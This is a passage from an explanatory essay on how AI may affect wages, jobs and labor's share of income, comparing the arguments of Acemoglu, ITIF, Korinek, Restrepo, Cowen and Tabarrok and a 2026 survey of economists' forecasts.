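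Their best-documented example of pro-worker AI is a chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built for workers with hearing impairments, who had to phone customers to get into buildings. The chatbot converts between speech and text. It closed the gap in customer reviews between these workers and others, and they went on to outperform their colleagues. By contrast, there are no wage data yet for an AI assistant that helps electricians diagnose faults.

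ITIF replied in August 2026 with *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, which calls the three economists "AI Luddites." ITIF argues that by their standard, nobody should have developed the tractor, and farmers should have received a better tool for planting seeds by hand. This misreads the economists' paper. ITIF classes the tractor as labor-augmenting, a category whose effect on workers the economists call ambiguous. They also write that technologies outside their definition may still be good for society, and they ask what is wrong with automation and answer, "Nothing, fundamentally." ITIF also presents the line that AI "will accelerate these worrisome trends" as the economists' own warning, but they were reporting a widespread concern.

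The tractor example illustrates a valid point, that much of the growth in living standards has come from doing old tasks with less labor. Acemoglu and colleagues call incremental automation "somewhat overrated" without measuring what a society would give up by having less of it. ITIF adds that many of the jobs that could be automated are unpleasant. It cites low job satisfaction among packers, cashiers and laborers, and wants machines to do more of that work so that people can move to better jobs. Acemoglu shares that hope, but since 1980 the better jobs have often required a degree.

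ITIF also says the economists treat displacement as the end of a person's working life. It cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that about 66 percent of people displaced from a job they had held for at least three years were working again, and 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. These figures refute the idea that displaced workers are usually shut out of work permanently, but Acemoglu and colleagues never claimed that and are concerned with what the next job pays.

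The figures are also less comforting than ITIF makes them sound. A third of the displaced workers had no job. Some had presumably retired, but even among those in their prime working years, a quarter had no job. ITIF notes that a majority of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before, but that majority would have to exceed three-quarters for most displaced workers to have recovered their old pay. And the figures cover everyone who lost a job because a plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position, whether or not technology was the cause. Many of them could take the same skills to another employer, which is harder for someone whose skills a machine has made less valuable.

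Acemoglu told Cowen that he has never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is allowed, and that public policy should play "a supporting role" to a change in what technology companies aspire to build. That rules out the charge of Luddism, a term that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. But "a supporting role" understates how much he and his co-authors want governments to do. They propose nine directions for policy, among them stricter antitrust enforcement, legal protection for workers whose expertise firms use to train AI, and equal taxes on hiring people and investing in equipment or software. ITIF attacks all three but doesn't mention that they also want looser occupational licensing, which would increase competition.

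A government that favors pro-worker AI in its grants and purchases must be able to recognize it. The economist Joshua Gans, a milder critic than ITIF, writes that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and isn't sure that anyone does. Two examples from Acemoglu and colleagues' paper support his doubt. One is an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work orders and checks the results by camera. The other is Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same and say the difference is the intention, which a grant officer can't easily observe. Taxing machines and employment equally avoids this problem because nobody has to classify the software. It could still discourage useful investment if Congress raised taxes on machines, but less so if Congress cut taxes on employment instead.

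### Why the labor share figures differ

Cowen told Acemoglu that the US labor share had fallen only from 62 to 60 percent after adjusting for equity compensation, which he called "hardly a tragedy." In September, Roytburg (2026) reported a record low of 52.8 percent in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. The two numbers measure different things. Cowen's measure of labor income includes the shares and stock options that companies give employees, which raises the labor share and makes its decline look smaller. The 52.8 percent comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which divides compensation by output for businesses outside farming.

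Two other measures of labor's share give different levels. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* calls the share "relatively stable" between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, though the 2023 figure, 57 percent, was the lowest in that range. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, by Commerce Department figures, pay and benefits fell below half of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

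Because levels aren't comparable across series, a trend has to come from a single one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labor share stood at around 63 percent for much of the postwar period and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Bureau reported 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026 and still called it the lowest on record, so it has presumably revised the second-quarter figure upward. With the same output, total pay would be about 19 percent higher at a share of 63 percent than at 53. On Cowen's numbers the difference would be about 3 percent, so much of the disagreement over how serious the fall has been comes from the choice of measure.

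Roughly four-fifths of the fall happened before the pandemic, and therefore before ChatGPT. The New York Fed researchers put the decline since the pandemic at 1.6 percentage points as of June 2026, out of a total of about 10. They also found that the recent decline resembled those after earlier recessions. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low came largely from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

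The labor share is therefore poor evidence that AI has hurt workers so far. Its decline could still support Acemoglu's argument, which also covers robots and office software, but economists have rival explanations, including globalization, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms.

A falling labor share can also accompany rising pay, as in the ten-task example. Autor, one of Acemoglu's co-authors, argues that it usually has. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the same changes raised output per hour by more than enough to compensate. The exact number deserves little weight because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which makes the result depend on the units in which they measure capital. They also assume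 competitive markets, and they expect a falling share to lower wages directly where market power causes it. Even if average pay rises, the owners of capital gain more, and most workers own little capital.

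## The dispute with Korinek over AI that can do all work

Acemoglu and the market-optimists all assume that some tasks will remain for people. Korinek asks what happens if none do. He begins with why wages rose. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input and most workers earned barely enough to live on. Machines then raised output enormously, but people had to run them, and the number of people grew much more slowly than the number of machines. This made labor scarce and pushed wages up, and living standards in rich countries are now about 20 times what they were.

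AGI would end the scarcity of labor. An employer who needed another accountant could run another copy of a program, and one who needed another warehouse worker could buy another robot. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects unprecedented productivity gains and a shrinking role for labor.

Korinek's argument doesn't depend on the lump-of-labor fallacy. Atkinson's insurance customers could spend their savings on new things, but machines would make those too. Korinek thinks past recoveries are no guide because they all happened while people were the scarce input. He also thinks that counting jobs misses the danger. Most adults have to work, so when employers want less labor, wages fall until most people who still need a job have one. Atkinson's predictions about unemployment could therefore prove correct even if Korinek is right.

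Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when wages would fall. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over ever more complex ones. Automation takes tasks away from people, while the growing stock of machines makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. In one simulation, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks and then plummet. That figure depends on the simulation's inputs, but the general pattern is a problem for the optimists because years of rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

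Autor and Kausik find a similar turning point, a labor share below which more automation lowers wages. They estimate that the United States and 11 other industrialized countries are still above it. Because of the problem with units in their formula, we can't use the estimate to judge how close the turning point is.

### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on industrial robots, is less gloomy than Korinek about pay, but not about workers' share of income. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can do any work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. People can still earn money in this economy because computing power always has other uses. But nobody will pay a person more than the cost of having a computer do the same work.

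A person can earn at most A × C an hour, where A is what one unit of computing adds to output when used elsewhere, and C is the number of units needed to replace an hour of the hardest work the person does. If replacing an hour of a nurse's hardest work takes 3 units, and each unit could produce $10 of something else, the nurse can earn at most $30 an hour. In the long run A and C level off, so this maximum stops rising while the economy keeps growing. If workers together earn $10 trillion in a $20 trillion economy, and their pay stays the same as the economy grows to $200 trillion, their share of income falls from 50 percent to 5 percent and continues toward zero.

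Restrepo separates the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work the economy could expand without, such as hospitality and live performance. Computers eventually do every kind of work in the first group, either alone or alongside people. Some work in the second group may stay entirely human, but only because people do it so cheaply that replacing them isn't worthwhile.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they work in the AI economy instead, they must be adding at least that much. This argument works if they need only their own labor. If they also need land or energy, they would have to bid against AI companies for it, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails, although he expects AI to increase the supply of energy and even usable land.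 Korinek thinks wages will fall faster than the price of energy.

The long run in this model could be far away. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the brains of 8 billion people have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. Computing capacity grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007. It could grow faster now, and AI may need much less computing than a brain for the same work.

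### Atkinson's doubts about AGI

The optimists have mostly answered Korinek's position without naming him. Atkinson came closest to a direct reply, after both men took part in a US Senate forum in November 2023. In *Anton Korinek's statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (2023), Korinek urged senators to prepare for advanced AI. The day after the forum, Atkinson published his objections to it in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), which names none of the speakers. He rejects the idea that AGI could be five years away and quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compares such forecasts to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drives.

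Atkinson also denies that automation lowers wages, arguing that labor markets, not employers, set them. Korinek would agree that markets set wages, but he worries that wages will fall once machines compete with workers.

Atkinson still held this view in 2025, but it is hard to maintain after the November 2026 results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

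The same tests give Atkinson some support, because they show weaker results where success is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Everyday work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times the figure at Google.

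Physical work is a bigger obstacle. Korinek himself puts purely mental work at only 10 to 20 percent of the economy, and says AI confined to it would not bring a dramatic takeoff in growth. But he expects investors to spend heavily on robots once physical work holds everything else back.

Atkinson gives the example of a self-driving school bus, which he thinks would still need an adult on board to watch the children. He is probably right, but the adult would no longer need to know how to drive a bus. Acemoglu's reasoning about scarce expertise implies that the job would remain but pay less.

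### Cowen's bottlenecks

Cowen's answer depends less on what AI can do. In May 2026 he told a New York audience that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. He estimates that 40 to 50 percent of US GDP, including government, universities, health care and nonprofits, will be very slow to adjust. He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, far below the 20 or 40 percent that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

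Slow institutions alone don't explain why Cowen's number is so low. If 45 percent of the economy kept growing at 2 percent and the rest grew at 10 percent, total growth would start at about 6.4 percent. For total growth to stay at 2.5 percent, the rest could grow by only 2.9 percent a year. Cowen must therefore also expect AI to make little difference to the growth of software companies, banks and factories, or expect bottlenecks within those industries to soon limit their gains.

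Bottlenecks protect jobs only while they last, and Restrepo's model suggests that many won't, because the work that holds back a growing economy becomes more and more valuable to automate. Legal bottlenecks could last longer, because if a state requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription, more computing power won't change that, and doctors have good reason to defend the rule. Korinek's scenario could therefore be technically possible long before it happened, but politics would then be protecting jobs, whereas the optimists usually credit markets.

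Cowen thinks that lawyers, consultants and finance partners may lose the most from AI, and that losing status will hurt them more than losing income.

### Comparative advantage

A common argument against Korinek is that people would have work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or do 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do one repair. The robot gives up 10 reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in repairs. Each repair the person does frees the robot to write 10 more reports, so employing both increases output.

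The argument is much less informative about pay. If the robot's time costs $100 an hour and a repair takes it six minutes, the repair costs $10, and no customer will pay a person more than that. If the robot's time falls to $10 an hour, the person can charge at most $1. Reports and repairs would also be cheaper, so a day's work would still buy as many of those as before. But rent may not fall, and food may not get cheaper either, because producing it takes land and energy that robots may also need.

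Restrepo corrects a common version of the argument, in which people and AI each specialize completely. When one side is large enough to produce both goods, it does so, and its costs set their relative price. If there are enough robots, some will do repairs, and their cost will determine what a human repairer earns.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), who is not Alex Tabarrok, discusses the awkward precedent of horses in *What About The Horses?*. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something after the engine arrived, yet most lost their work and their numbers collapsed. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a horse's work will pay for its feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote, but these protect their income without making their labor more valuable.

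### A three-day week

Alex Tabarrok accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI could greatly reduce the need for work. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work*, he points out that 40 percent unemployment would cut total working hours by the same amount as shortening everyone's week from five days to three. Whether that reduction is a catastrophe depends on how society shares the work and the income.

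He says it has happened before. Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 today, also a fall of 40 percent, and unemployment did not rise to match. Work's share of a person's whole life fell further, from about 30 percent to about 10 percent, because people also spend longer in childhood and retirement.

But hourly pay rose enormously over those 150 years. A worker who goes from five days to three needs 67 percent more per hour to earn the same each week, and Korinek objects that hourly pay may fall. The hours are also hard to share among people with different skills, since an unemployed typist can't take over two days of a surgeon's week.

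Employers also don't seem eager to give workers back the time AI saves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes a technology executive who now does eight hours of work in two and uses the remaining hours to get more done. Tabarrok suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays. These would spread the leisure, but wouldn't provide the income to support it.

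### A smaller share of a larger economy

Tabarrok's other argument deals with the money. As in the ten-task example, workers can gain from a smaller share if output grows enough. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, he assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow at 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to g, the share that leaves workers as a group no worse off after ten years is:

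60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))¹⁰

Tabarrok works through three scenarios. In one, with 5 percent growth, GDP ends up about 34 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and labor's share can fall to about 45 percent before a transfer has to make up the difference. In another, with 10 percent growth, GDP ends up more than twice as large as it would have been without AI, and labor's share can fall to 28 percent.

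| Scenario | Growth per year | Labor's share after ten years | Share that keeps workers whole | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econ-pessimist, after Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59.4% | 2.7% |
| Econ-optimist, after Cowen and Tabarrok | 4.1% | 51.4% | 48.9% | None |
| Techno-optimist, after Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

The fourth column applies his formula to the rounded growth rates, so the first row is off by a tenth of a point. In the last row, workers receive less than a quarter of GDP, yet a transfer of only about 5 percent of GDP would fully compensate them.

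That result depends heavily on growth. If labor's share fell to 22.9 percent but the economy grew at only 5 percent, the transfer would have to be 22 percent of GDP. If labor's share fell to zero, as in Restrepo's long run, workers would need a transfer of 28 percent of GDP even with 10 percent growth.

Tabarrok's econ-optimist scenario also assumes much faster growth than Cowen forecast in May. At Cowen's 2.5 percent, labor's share can fall only from 60 to about 57 percent before workers fall behind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of that share has dropped by about 10 points since the early 2000s, and another decade of decline at that pace would exceed that limit.

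Cowen's and Tabarrok's reassurances therefore apply to different scenarios. In Cowen's, slow change protects jobs but produces little extra income to compensate anyone who loses one. Tabarrok's fast growth could pay for generous compensation, but it requires AI to get past the bottlenecks that were protecting jobs. The bad case for both is AI that replaces many workers without adding much to output, and Tabarrok acknowledges that redistribution would then be very difficult.

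Many workers may lose income even when the total earned by all workers stays the same. If ten people earn $60,000 each, and then nine earn $40,000 and one earns $240,000, the total is still $600,000. Restrepo's model produces this kind of split when AI improves in sudden jumps. People whose work AI can't yet do earn a large premium, which disappears once AI can do their last remaining task. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees a similar premium in today's building trades, where workers on data centers earn about 32 percent more than those on other projects.

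The transfers would also need political approval. Tabarrok would cut federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of GDP, and replace them with a broad consumption tax that people living off their capital would also pay. Cutting payroll taxes doesn't help people without wages, so he would add some direct payments for them.

ITIF sees no need to redesign the tax system and opposes shifting taxes toward capital. It calculates that tax revenue would fall below its starting level only if labor's share dropped from 57 to roughly 21 percent over ten years. This is a lenient test because ITIF's revenue figures grow by about 4 percent a year, which evidently includes inflation, and the same number of dollars would buy much less after ten years.

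### What forecasters expect

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with highly accurate records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, as Cowen does, while typical official and private forecasts were about 2 percent.

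The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and is at least as cheap and reliable. This is close to Korinek's premise, although the scenario covers only what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of wealth.

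These forecasts fall between the two camps. Ten million lost jobs is more than the optimists' slogans suggest but far short of the end of human work. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts came from differences between the AI scenarios, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. If that is right, better results from METR won't settle the dispute between Korinek and the optimists. But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts go to 2050. Two experts who imagine the same AI in 2030 may still imagine very different AI by 2050, so some of their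 apparent disagreement about economics may be about technology.

The survey also shows how hard it would be to agree on compensation. Of the economists, 37 percent supported a universal basic income and 14 percent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 48 and 57 percent of the public. Economists liked retraining best, at 72 percent, but they gave the survey's retraining program only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy.
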